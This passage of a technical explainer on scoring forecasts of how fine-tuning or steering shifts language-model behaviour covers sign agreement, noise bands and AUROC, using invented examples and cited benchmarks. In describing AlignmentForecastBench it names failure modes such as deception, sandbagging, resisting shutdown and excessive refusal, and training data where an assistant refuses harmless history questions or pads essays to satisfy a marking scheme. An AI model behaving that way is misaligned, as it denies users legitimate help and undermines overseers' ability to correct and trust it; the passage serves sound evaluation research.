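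Subtracting the baseline would give both forecasters in the table a score of zero. This is fair if the user needs one prediction per behaviour and all mistakes are equally bad, since the selective forecaster makes as many mistakes as the constant one. But the score would hide the selective forecaster's value to a user who is mainly looking for falls, for example in a model's willingness to refuse dangerous requests. When the selective forecaster predicts a fall, the behaviour falls half the time, compared with a fifth of the time overall.

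The same problem affects forecasts of events. The event occurs in about 22% of Chen and colleagues' test cases, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time. They therefore also use a resampled test set in which the event occurs in half the cases. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Sol has an accuracy of 48.8% on that set and Claude Fable 5 has 51.0%, while the researchers' own method reaches 69.7%. On a set split evenly like this, the Peirce score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 69.7% corresponds to 0.39.

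The baseline also depends on how each behaviour is named. Refusal fell by 12 points in the invented example, but a researcher who measured "compliance" instead would have recorded a rise. Renaming refusal, hedging and admitting error this way would make eight of the ten shifts positive. The two forecasters would still get 9 and 5 right, because their forecasts would change sign too, but the baseline would rise from 50% to 80%. A baseline that predicts each behaviour's usual direction, learned from earlier interventions, avoids this problem and is usually harder to beat.

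### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

The standard significance test for directional forecasts comes from Pesaran and Timmermann's *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance* (1992). It compares sign agreement with the agreement to expect if forecasts and outcomes had nothing to do with each other. If a share $p_f$ of the forecasts and a share $p_s$ of the measured shifts are positive, that expected agreement is

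$$p_* = p_f\,p_s + (1-p_f)(1-p_s).$$

The test statistic divides the difference by its standard error. In the version that statsmodels uses,

$$S = \frac{\hat p - p_*}{\sqrt{v - w}}, \qquad v = \frac{p_*(1-p_*)}{n},$$

$$w = \frac{(2p_s-1)^2\,p_f(1-p_f) + (2p_f-1)^2\,p_s(1-p_s)}{n}.$$

If a forecaster has no directional skill and there are many cases, $S$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values above about 2 are unlikely to be luck. The selective forecaster has $p_*$ = 0.608 and $S$ = 5.1. For the constant forecaster, the numerator and denominator of $S$ are both zero, so the test gives no result.

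Forecaster 1 has $S$ = 2.58, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.005 under the normal approximation. Ten behaviours are too few for that approximation, and Fisher's exact test gives 0.024. According to *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts* (2024), the usual tests of direction all need assumptions of this kind, for instance about the expected count in each cell of the two-by-two table.

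A more serious difficulty is that behaviours move together. In the steering study, a single pattern, in which steering makes answers either more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the shifts. A forecaster who guesses only which of the two will happen will get the signs right for initiative, giving examples and several other behaviours, and the test would count those as separate successes. Ong and colleagues deal with this by resampling each steered behaviour together with all its side effects when they calculate uncertainty.

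A forecaster can also predict the direction of change well but its size poorly. The economist Steve Cook gives a teaching example with two forecasts of the same series, where only the forecast with the larger errors passes the Pesaran–Timmermann test.

### Why tiny shifts spoil the measure

Sign agreement counts a 1-point shift as much as a 24-point shift, although the sign of a very small shift may be due to measurement error. If the true shift is $\delta$ and the measurement error is normal with standard error $\sigma$, the measured shift has the correct sign with probability $\Phi(|\delta|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 98% when the true shift is two standard errors, 84% when it is one, and 69% when it is half of one. So if the true shifts are all one standard error in size, even a forecaster who knows every true direction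 will agree with the measured sign only 84% of the time.

Suppose the developer in the invented example tested each behaviour on 200 conversations before fine-tuning and 200 afterwards. For a behaviour that occurs in about 20% of conversations, the standard error of the shift would be 4 percentage points. If this held for all ten behaviours and the true shifts were exactly those in the table, a forecaster who predicted every true direction correctly would match 8.8 of the 10 measured signs on average. Forecaster 1's score of 9 is slightly above that average, so its one mistake is not evidence against it.

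There are several ways to reduce the influence of tiny shifts, and they give different scores:

| Cases scored | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All ten behaviours | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Measured shift larger than 4 points | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Measured shift of at least 10 points | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All ten, weighted by measured size | 99% | 63% |
| Each forecaster's four largest forecasts | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

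**Dropping shifts inside a noise band.** A noise band is a range around zero within which a shift could easily be due to chance. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) use one to score forecasts about recommendation models, which choose the posts or adverts to show. They test a proposed change on a scaled-down model to predict its effect on the full one. To set the band, they trained the unchanged model repeatedly and took the standard deviation of its results. For one model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.755 to 0.80 across all 14 held-out changes, depending on the method, and 1.0 across the six outside the band. Fewer than 10% of changes had effects with different signs in the small and full models, and most of those were inside the band.

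One standard deviation is a narrow band. If errors are normally distributed, a change with no effect would land outside it about 32% of the time, and more often if the result for the unchanged model is also noisy. A wider band would make this less likely but would leave fewer than six changes to score.

The band used by Chen and colleagues covers the shifts that ordinary fine-tuning causes as well as measurement error. They fine-tuned each model on six harmless question-and-answer datasets, on subjects such as astronomy and music theory, and recorded how much each failure mode changed. A rise counts only if it exceeds the average of these harmless shifts by a multiple of their standard deviation. They chose the multiple for each model so that no more than 5% of shifts from harmless datasets left out of the calculation would count. A significance test alone would have been too lenient, because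 with 200 questions it can detect a rise of half a percentage point. The band is more useful to a developer, who wants to know whether a dataset does something that ordinary fine-tuning would not, but it requires six extra training runs per model.

Any band creates borderline cases. When Chen and colleagues simulated repeating their measurements, 2.2% of all labels changed. The changes were concentrated in four cases with rises of less than one point, whose labels changed 32% of the time. Doubling the number of answers per question would cut that 32% to 3.6%.

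**Weighting by size** divides the total size of the shifts whose direction the forecaster got right by the total size of all shifts. Forecaster 1 gets 86 of 87 points and Forecaster 2 gets 55 (63%). This avoids a cut-off, but a single large shift can dominate the score. Without verbosity, Forecaster 2 would drop to 49%. The sizes must also be comparable between behaviours, which is doubtful for a judge's scores.

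**Scoring the largest predicted shifts.** The evaluator can instead score only the behaviours for which the forecaster predicted the largest shifts. Forecaster 2 does better here than on the largest measured shifts, because it predicted a large shift for hedging in the right direction, and its wrong forecast for sycophancy was just too small to make the top four. This rule scores each forecaster on a different set of behaviours. Two of Forecaster 1's four, giving examples and asking clarifying questions, had measured shifts of only 5 and 4 points.

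### Selection by forecast and by outcome

A user knows the size of a forecast before the intervention but learns the size of the measured shift only afterwards. If a method gets the direction right for 95% of large measured shifts, the user can't tell which new forecasts that figure applies to. The user can act on the method's accuracy on flagged cases, because those are known before the intervention.

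Selecting by outcome can also reward bad forecasts. Suppose a behaviour has a 95% chance of falling by 2 points and a 5% chance of rising by 20. The sensible forecast is "down". But if the evaluator scores only measured shifts of at least 10 points, "up" will be right every time it is scored, even though it is wrong 19 times out of 20 overall. Weighting by size reduces this problem. In this example, the many small falls count for more in total than the rare large rises, so "down" still scores better.

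*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the effect with simulated data. It compares the best possible forecast with an "extremist" version that adds 2.5 to every prediction. Over all cases, the average error is 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist looks better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. The paper recommends grouping cases by the forecast and never by the outcome, as does *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023).

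This objection also applies to a noise band, because a band selects cases by outcome too. A narrow band is still reasonable, since the cases it removes have no reliable sign to predict. The objection becomes stronger as the band widens and starts to exclude shifts that were small but real. A paper that uses a band should therefore also report the score for all cases, as Wesanekar and colleagues do for their rank correlation.

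### Signs in the steering study

Ong and colleagues report sign agreement with both kinds of selection. Each case pairs one steered behaviour with one measured behaviour. They flag the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, and call an effect large if its measured size is in the top tenth. "Caught" effects are large effects that the method also flagged. Propagation is their full method, and raw cosine similarity is again the comparison.

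| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct sign, all flagged cases: propagation | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Correct sign, all flagged cases: raw cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Large effects caught by propagation | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| Correct sign, caught effects: propagation | 90% | 97% | 91% |
| Correct sign, caught effects: raw cosine | 95% | 89% | 94% |

Propagation predicts the direction of change better than always guessing the more common sign, which would be right for 50 to 58% of the flagged cases. Propagation is right for 68, 78 and 71%, and the uncertainty intervals for these figures all lie above that baseline.

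The figures of 90, 97 and 91% are impressive, but they apply only to flagged cases that turned out to be large, and the user can't know beforehand which those are. The method flagged only 19, 23 and 18% of the large effects. Because the flagged group and the large group each contain a tenth of all cases, these are also the shares of flagged cases that were large. On the rest of the flagged cases, the figures imply that propagation got about 63, 72 and 67% of the signs right.

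Flagging more cases catches more of the large effects but modestly lowers sign accuracy. When Ong and colleagues flagged half of all cases, they caught 62, 69 and 65% of the large effects and got the sign right on 85, 88 and 86% of those. Measurement noise explains few of the remaining errors. When they measured the side effects on two separate halves of the prompts, the signs of the 100 largest effects in each half agreed at least 99.3% of the time. Steering the model and reading the same probes from its real activations would not help much either. With the top tenth of cases flagged again, this method gets the sign right on 90, 98 and 89% of the large effects it catches.

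Propagation compares less favourably with raw cosine similarity than with always predicting the more common sign. For fairness, the comparison covers only cases where both methods can make a forecast, and each method flags its own top tenth. Propagation's lead in sign agreement was 1.4 percentage points on Gemma-3-4B (interval −5.7 to 7.6), 2.3 on Gemma-3-12B (−3.7 to 9.8) and 4.1 on Qwen2.5-7B (−2.7 to 10.2). All three intervals include zero, so propagation has no clear advantage here. It ranks whole profiles better than raw cosine similarity, but these results don't show that it is better at predicting the direction of the effects it flags. Its advantage in coverage is firmer, because cosine similarity needs a working steering direction for the measured behaviour as well, and 19 to 28% of the cases propagation flagged involved behaviours without a validated one.

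### A limit on symmetric predictors

Cosine similarity has another weakness that more data cannot fix. It is symmetric, so for any two directions A and B, it must predict the same sign for the effect of steering A on B as for the effect of steering B on A. The real effects can have opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

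Ong and colleagues looked at mutual pairs, in which each behaviour significantly affects the other. In 18 to 26% of these pairs, the two effects had opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs on the three models). Few of these seem to result from noise. When the researchers identified opposite-sign pairs using half of the prompts, 92 to 99% kept both signs in the other half.

The best possible score for a symmetric predictor follows directly. Each mutual pair contains two effects. If they have the same sign, the predictor can get both right, and if they have opposite signs, it gets exactly one right whichever sign it chooses. If a share $q$ of the pairs have opposite signs, the highest possible sign agreement is

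$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

The limit is 91% for $q$ = 0.18 and 87% for $q$ = 0.26. It applies to every symmetric measure of similarity, including whitened cosine similarity. Propagation avoids the limit because it represents the steered behaviour with a steering direction and the measured behaviour with a probe, so swapping the two behaviours can change the forecast.

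The limit applies only to mutual pairs and cannot explain most of the heuristic's errors. Raw cosine similarity gets the sign wrong on 25 to 34% of flagged cases, depending on the model, but symmetry alone would force errors on only 9 to 13% of effects in mutual pairs. The opposite-sign effects also tend to be slightly smaller than the typical significant effect, so weighting the score by effect size would penalise a symmetric predictor less.

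## Can the forecast separate large changes from small ones?

An intervention usually changes many behaviours a little and a few a lot, and developers mostly worry about the large changes. To score a forecast on these, an evaluator labels each measured shift by whether it exceeds a threshold but leaves the forecast as a number. AUROC then measures how well the forecast separates the behaviours whose shifts exceeded the threshold from the rest.

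### From a threshold and a cut to a curve

In the literature, "threshold" often refers to two different limits. Here, the threshold is the limit on the measured shift that the evaluator sets once to define the event. The cut is a limit on the forecast, and a user who picks one flags every behaviour whose forecast is at or above it.

Each cut produces two rates. The hit rate (or true positive rate) is the share of events that the user flags, and the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of non-events that the user flags. Suppose the event is a rise of at least 10 points, which occurred for verbosity and sycophancy but not for the other eight behaviours. Lowering the cut through Forecaster 1's numbers gives:

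| Cut on the forecast | Newly flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| above 0.90 | nothing | 0/2 | 0/8 |
| 0.90 | Giving examples | 0/2 | 1/8 |
| 0.70 | Verbosity | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0.60 | Humour | 1/2 | 2/8 |
| 0.50 | Sycophancy | 2/2 | 2/8 |
| −0.05 | Citing sources | 2/2 | 3/8 |
| … | … | 2/2 | … |
| −0.80 | Clarifying questions | 2/2 | 8/8 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate (vertical) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal) for every possible cut. As the cut loosens, each newly flagged behaviour moves the curve up a step if it had the event and right a step if it didn't. The curve for a perfect forecast goes straight up and then straight across, so the area under it is 1. If the forecast is unrelated to the outcome, the curve stays near the diagonal and the area is about 0.5.

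Forecaster 1's curve has height 0 over the first eighth of the horizontal axis, 1/2 over the second eighth and 1 over the remaining six eighths. The area under the curve is 1/16 + 12/16 = 13/16, or about 0.81.

The area can also be found by counting pairs. Each step to the right is one non-event, and the height of the curve there is the share of events with a higher forecast. Adding up the steps therefore gives the share of all pairs of an event and a non-event in which the event has the higher forecast. With $n_1$ events, $n_0$ non-events, and tied forecasts counting as half,

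$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i \in \text{events}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{non-events}} \Big( \mathbb{I}(f_i > f_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{I}(f_i = f_j) \Big).$$

The double sum is the Mann–Whitney statistic, a test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Forecaster 1 orders 13 of the 16 pairs correctly. Forecaster 2 orders 10 correctly, because its forecast for verbosity is higher than its forecasts for all eight non-events, but its forecast for sycophancy (−0.60) is higher than only two of them.

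AUROC is thus pairwise accuracy restricted to pairs on opposite sides of the threshold. Ranking verbosity (+24) above sycophancy (+11) doesn't affect it, because both changes count as large. Within the pairs it compares, only the order of the two forecasts matters, so halving every stated probability would leave AUROC unchanged.

### The choice of event can decide the winner

The user can define many events from the same ten shifts. To find falls, the user flags the lowest forecasts first, and to find changes in either direction, they start with the forecasts that have the largest absolute values.

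| Event | Base rate | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rise of at least 10 points | 2 in 10 | 13/16 = 0.81 | 10/16 = 0.63 |
| Fall of at least 10 points | 2 in 10 | 13/16 = 0.81 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| Change of at least 10 points, either way | 4 in 10 | 12/24 = 0.50 | 23/24 = 0.96 |
| Change of at least 5 points, either way | 6 in 10 | 17/24 = 0.71 | 24/24 = 1.00 |

Forecaster 1 is clearly better at predicting large rises and at predicting large falls. But at predicting large changes regardless of direction, it does no better than guessing, while Forecaster 2 makes only one mistake. Forecaster 2's errors of direction don't count here, just as they don't count when changes are ranked by size.

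The threshold matters as well as the direction. Lowering it from 10 points to 5 raises Forecaster 1's score from 0.50 to 0.71 with the same forecasts. Most of the gain comes from one behaviour, giving examples, which rose by exactly 5 points. Forecaster 1 predicted its largest change there, so the lower threshold turns a bad mistake into a success.

A single threshold for all behaviours also assumes that a point means the same everywhere. *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly flawed data makes a model misbehave broadly, is a case where this may fail. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for it, argues that raw shifts aren't comparable between behaviours that start from different rates, because some have much less room to rise. It therefore divides each shift by the room available. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the scaled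 shift is

$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 31% covers 14% of the remaining distance to 100%, while a rise from 60% to 68% covers 20%. Only the first counts as an event if the threshold is 10 points, and only the second does if the threshold is 15% of the remaining distance. Both definitions are valid, but a forecaster tuned to one may score poorly on the other.

The best way to choose the threshold is to look at the decision that depends on it. If a developer would withdraw a dataset over a 5-point rise in sycophancy, the threshold is 5 points, and the evaluator should fix it before seeing any forecasts. Testing a few other thresholds shows how much the result depends on this choice. In a related problem, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) turns a continuous quality score for each answer into a yes-or-no error, checks how sensitive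 the results are to the threshold, and keeps the continuous score for analyses that don't need a yes-or-no outcome.

### Averaging over every threshold

An evaluator with no particular threshold in mind could compute AUROC at every threshold, as Gneiting and Walz (2019) do in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*. They call the sequence of curves a ROC movie, with one frame per threshold. They then take a weighted average of the AUROC values, called the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA).

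Ten different shifts allow nine thresholds that leave at least one behaviour on each side. If a threshold leaves $c$ of $n$ behaviours below it, and no two shifts are equal, its weight is

$$w_c = \frac{6\,c\,(n-c)}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

| Event: signed shift of at least | Weight | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| +24 | 5% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| +11 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| +5 | 13% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
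| +3 | 15% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| +1 | 15% | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| −2 | 15% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| −4 | 13% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| −7 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| −12 | 5% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Weighted average (CPA) | | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Gneiting and Walz prove that, without ties, this average is Spearman's rho on a different scale:

$$\text{CPA} = \frac{\rho + 1}{2}.$$

The invented example shows why. Two behaviours that are three places apart in the measured order have three thresholds between them, so the average counts that pair three times. The nine thresholds give 165 comparisons in total. Forecaster 1 puts seven pairs in the wrong order, and the distances within those pairs add up to 12, so its CPA is 1 − 12/165 = 0.927, which matches (0.855 + 1)/2. Counting every pair once instead gives pairwise accuracy, which equals (τ + 1)/2 and is also called the C index, a common measure in medicine.

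This result allows a rough translation between studies. On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues' steering forecaster had an average rho of 0.35 for a new steered behaviour, which corresponds to an average AUROC of about 0.68 over all signed thresholds.

Rho's weights are largest for thresholds in the middle of the list, which in this example separate a rise of 1 point from a fall of 2. They are smallest for the two thresholds that single out the largest rise or the largest fall. Forecaster 2 is perfect at both and Forecaster 1 at neither, but these thresholds make up only 11% of the average. For someone concerned only about very large rises, the AUROC for that event is more useful than rho, which mostly reflects other comparisons. Plotting AUROC against the threshold, which Gneiting and Walz also suggest, would show the result for large rises alongside those other comparisons.

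CPA and rho differ when outcomes are tied, and CPA is then the better measure. A forecast that perfectly separates two groups of tied outcomes gets a CPA of 1, but its rho can be well below 1, as in the logic puzzles of Levy and colleagues. For an outcome with only two values, CPA equals AUROC. CPA also changes little when a coarse outcome replaces a continuous one. When normally distributed data are split at the median, CPA changes by less than 2%, whereas the C index can change by about 10%.

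### AlignmentForecastBench

AlignmentForecastBench, built by Chen and colleagues, is the largest test of AUROC on forecasts of fine-tuning. Each of its over 5,000 cases combines a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, and the forecaster predicts whether training that model on that dataset will make the failure mode "emerge". The cases cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including sycophancy, deception, excessive refusal, resisting shutdown and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

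Ten of the datasets each demonstrate one failure in one subject. In one, the assistant refuses harmless history questions as too sensitive, and in another it pads students' essays to satisfy a marking scheme. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that a monitoring model did not flag as unsafe. Six more contain harmless questions and answers. The other sixteen datasets come from two real collections of training conversations. Some of these datasets are clean, and in others flawed examples make up 10, 25 or 50% of the data.

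Chen and colleagues measure a failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, exactly one of which is misaligned. The model answers each question 20 times, and its failure rate is the share of its answers that are misaligned. This test is easy to run and repeat, but picking an answer from a list isn't the same as misbehaving in an open conversation.

A failure mode counts as emerged only if the shift passes two tests:

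1. The rise is statistically significant. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the model's answers before and after fine-tuning question by question, must give p < 0.05.
2. The average rise exceeds a floor, which is the top of the noise band discussed earlier for harmless fine-tuning of the same model.

The test is meant to resemble the situation of a developer whose new model is stronger than any before it. Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models, among them GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, together with nine datasets, and tested only on cases where both the model and the dataset were new. This left 426 cases, of which 95 (22%) emerged. The held-out models are still weaker than the frontier models that made the forecasts, so the benchmark provides little evidence about forecasting a model more capable than the forecaster.

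The paper's own method, the decomposed forecaster, uses a logistic regression to turn four numbers available before fine-tuning into a probability. The first is how often the failure mode emerged in the training cases. The second is a rating of how coherently the dataset pushes towards that failure mode, and the third is the highest such rating for any failure mode, used as a sign of how broadly the data corrupts the model. The fourth is the model's rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning. The regression was fitted on 2,336 cases from the 12 weaker models.

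| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.79 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| How often the failure mode emerged in training cases, alone | 0.71 |
| Inkling, an open-weight model fine-tuned on the outcomes | 0.68 |
| 17 frontier models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Each target model forecasting its own change | 0.45 |

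The 95 events and 331 non-events make 31,445 pairs, and the decomposed forecaster puts about 80% of them in the right order. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the frontier models asked directly, but its AUROC of 0.65 is worse than that of a forecaster that has never seen the dataset and only looks up how often each failure mode emerged before. With the four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ordered the pairs almost as well as the decomposed forecaster, although its probabilities were less accurate, which AUROC doesn't measure.

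Chen and colleagues report a one-standard-error range of 0.774 to 0.827 for the decomposed forecaster's score. They calculated it as if the 426 cases were independent, but the cases come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. When they repeated the whole procedure with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. Even the lowest value is higher than the score of the best frontier model asked directly, but it doesn't exceed the simple look-up's score by a clear margin.

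### What the definition of "emerged" does to the score

The two-part rule works as a shift threshold that varies between models. A model that drifts a lot under harmless training has a high floor, so the same 3-point rise can count as emergence in one model and not in another. On very stable models the floor is close to zero, so whether a rise counts depends mostly on whether it is significant. About 15% of the events outside the harmless datasets are rises of less than one point.

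Chen and colleagues checked how much these tiny events matter by changing the rule and rescoring the same forecasts. Requiring a rise of at least 1 point relabelled 5 of the 95 events as non-events and lowered AUROC from 0.801 to 0.792. Requiring at least 2 points relabelled 14 and raised AUROC to 0.828. Deleting the small events instead of relabelling them gave AUROCs of 0.799 and 0.832, respectively. The result is stable under small changes to the rule, and the forecaster seems slightly better at predicting larger rises.

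However, all of these variants stay within 2 points of the original rule, so a developer who would only act on a rise of 10 points can't infer the relevant AUROC from them. That AUROC could be higher, because large effects tend to be easier to predict, but it would be based on fewer events. Counting large falls as events would change the rule more. The benchmark treats a fall in excessive refusal as a non-event, but some falls may mean that the model has become too compliant.

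The variable floor also puts the frontier models at a disadvantage. Their prompt describes the rule but doesn't give the floor, since finding it requires six fine-tuning runs. Because the floor differs from case to case, a model that doesn't know it will get some of the order wrong. A single unknown threshold would do little harm, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. The decomposed forecaster learned from labels that already reflected the floors. Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the gap this explains.

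### Which pairs the score compares

A pooled AUROC compares every event with every non-event, including pairs that no user would need to compare. In AlignmentForecastBench, one pair might compare sycophancy in GPT-4.1 after training on business advice with resistance to shutdown in a Qwen model after training on health questions. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC separately within each failure mode and within each dataset, and averaged the results.

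| Information used | All pairs | Same failure mode | Same dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How often the failure mode emerged before | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| The above, plus the model's starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| Both, plus how broadly the data corrupts | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

The look-up that beat every frontier model gives the same number to every case within a failure mode, so its AUROC there is 0.5, no better than chance. A developer deciding which dataset to use for a given model needs to compare cases within a failure mode, which requires information from reading the data. Within a single dataset, however, reading the data adds almost nothing to the metadata. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, and only weakly estimates how a particular model will respond to it.

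Pooling can change which method ranks first. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests ways of detecting false statements by language models, used cross-validation, dividing its data into several parts and scoring each in turn. On long-text questions, a method called Gated Hybrid had the highest AUROC, 0.731, when the researchers averaged the AUROCs of the parts. When they pooled the scores from all the parts and calculated a single AUROC, it fell to 0.688, behind another method at 0.728. The test had only 30 questions, which is probably too few to tell which method is better.

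### Why the base rate drops out

Making the event rarer doesn't by itself change AUROC. The hit rate depends only on events and the false-alarm rate only on non-events, so copying every non-event ten times would leave both rates, and therefore the curve, unchanged. Correlation between a forecast and a yes-or-no outcome uses all the cases together, so it does depend on the proportion that are events.

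Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) encountered this difference in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, when they tested whether language models explain their answers honestly. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. A faithful explanation should mention the word if it changed the answer, so a mention of the word serves as the forecast, and a changed answer is the event being forecast.

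Their first measure, the phi-CCT, is the correlation between these two yes-or-no variables. If $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $k$ the number of events per non-event, it equals

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(H - F)}{\sqrt{(kH + F)\,\big(k(1-H) + (1-F)\big)}}.$$

Suppose explanations mention 80% of the inserted words that changed the answer (H = 0.80) and 20% of those that didn't (F = 0.20). If half of the inserted words changed the answer, φ is 0.60. On the ComVE dataset, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. At that base rate φ would be 0.17, although the explanations would distinguish the two kinds of word equally well. AUROC is 0.80 in both cases, because for a single yes-or-no forecast it equals (1 + H − F)/2, which is the Peirce score rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

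The low base rate also distorted comparisons between explanations. When most words have no effect, mentioning an unimportant word lowers the correlation much more than leaving out an important one. Qwen therefore appeared more faithful when told to be concise than when told to be comprehensive. Siegel and colleagues saw this as a fault, because the base rate came mostly from their own choice of words to insert.

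Their replacement, F-AUROC, uses the length of the explanation as a variable threshold. They asked each model for explanations under five instructions and plotted the five pairs of rates. Four instructions ranged from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and the fifth didn't mention length. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of those points. Across the instruction-tuned models they ran themselves, it rose with accuracy on the underlying tasks more consistently than the correlation measures did. This fits their view that F-AUROC is less noisy, but it would be strong evidence only if more accurate models are also more faithful.

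AUROC is also better suited to comparing forecasts of behaviour because it does not depend on the base rate, which in a benchmark is set by how many harmful datasets its builders included. Users still need to consider the base rate in practice, because when an event is rare, most flagged cases may be false alarms.

AUROC is independent of the base rate only when the mix of cases within each group stays the same and just the proportions of the groups change. Moving the threshold breaks this condition by reassigning borderline cases, and adding easier cases breaks it too. If the developer in the invented example had also measured ten behaviours that never move, and both forecasters had predicted almost no change for them, this would add 40 easy pairs when a large change is defined as at least 10 points either way. Forecaster 1's AUROC would rise from 12/24 = 0.50 to 52/64 = 0.81, even though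 the forecaster would be no better at predicting the original ten behaviours. A benchmark full of obviously safe cases can produce a high AUROC in the same way.

### Cuts that nobody would use

The area under the curve includes every cut, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. A developer who can investigate only a few warnings will never use the right-hand side of the curve, where most non-events are flagged. This matters when two curves cross. For rises of at least 10 points, Forecaster 1 has the larger area (0.81 against 0.63), but the curves start in the opposite order:

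| False alarms allowed, out of 8 | Forecaster 1: events found | Forecaster 2: events found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

A developer who tolerates no false alarms should prefer Forecaster 2. Crossing curves are common, and people who work with AUROC have long known about them. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) mentions the problem and then makes a deeper objection to AUROC.

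The objection starts from the cost of mistakes. Let a false alarm cost $c$ and a missed event cost $1 - c$, and let π be the base rate. A user who chooses cut $t$ then has an average loss of

$$L(c, t) = c\,(1-\pi)\,F(t) + (1-c)\,\pi\,\big(1 - H(t)\big).$$

The best cut depends on $c$. When $c$ is unknown, a sensible evaluator would average the smallest possible loss over a range of plausible values, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average, with an average loss of 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) for a smooth curve without dents. But the weights come from the forecaster's own distribution of scores. One forecaster's scores may cluster around the best cut for a user who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, while another's cluster around the best cut for a user who considers them equally bad. Comparing the two forecasters by AUROC then applies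 a different standard to each, even though how bad a mistake is depends on the problem, not on who made the forecast.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, give two answers. As a measure of ranking, AUROC involves no costs, so the objection doesn't apply. It also has a consistent reading as an average loss if users don't choose the best cut. Suppose a user picks a case at random and takes its forecast as the cut, and all balances between the two mistakes are equally likely. The expected loss, with both kinds of mistake scaled to count equally overall, is then

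$$\frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

for every forecaster. The random cut is costly, since even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4.

The first answer is convincing for a study that only asks whether forecasts contain useful information. The second resolves the mathematical objection, and Flach and colleagues are right that users often fail to choose the best cutoff, but few would choose one at random. Once a developer plans to act on warnings, the relative seriousness of different mistakes matters, and AUROC doesn't take it into account.

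Hand's solution is the H measure, which averages the smallest possible loss using the same weights for every forecaster. The original default weights were symmetric, treating the two mistakes alike. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, replaced them after hearing from researchers who studied very rare events, one of whom had a base rate of 0.03%. The new default puts the most weight on $c = \pi$, so a missed event counts for more when events are rarer. With AlignmentForecastBench's 22% base rate, it puts the most weight on treating a missed emergence as about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos still prefer that researchers choose weights to suit their problem and report the default alongside.

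A simpler remedy is partial AUROC, which measures only the area under the curve up to a maximum false-alarm rate. For rises of at least 10 points and a maximum rate of 25%, Forecaster 1 covers 25% of the available area and Forecaster 2 covers 50%, the reverse of their order under full AUROC. Partial AUROC still averages over several cuts, but it excludes those with false-alarm rates that no user would accept.

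The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to explain than AUROC and closer to a decision. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) reports both for an audit that detects whether a developer broke the rules by training on private documents. The audit scored 50 models trained in compliance and 50 in violation. On one dataset, AUROC was 0.756 and the audit detected 67% of the violations at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. On another, AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.762, but the hit rate was only 60%.

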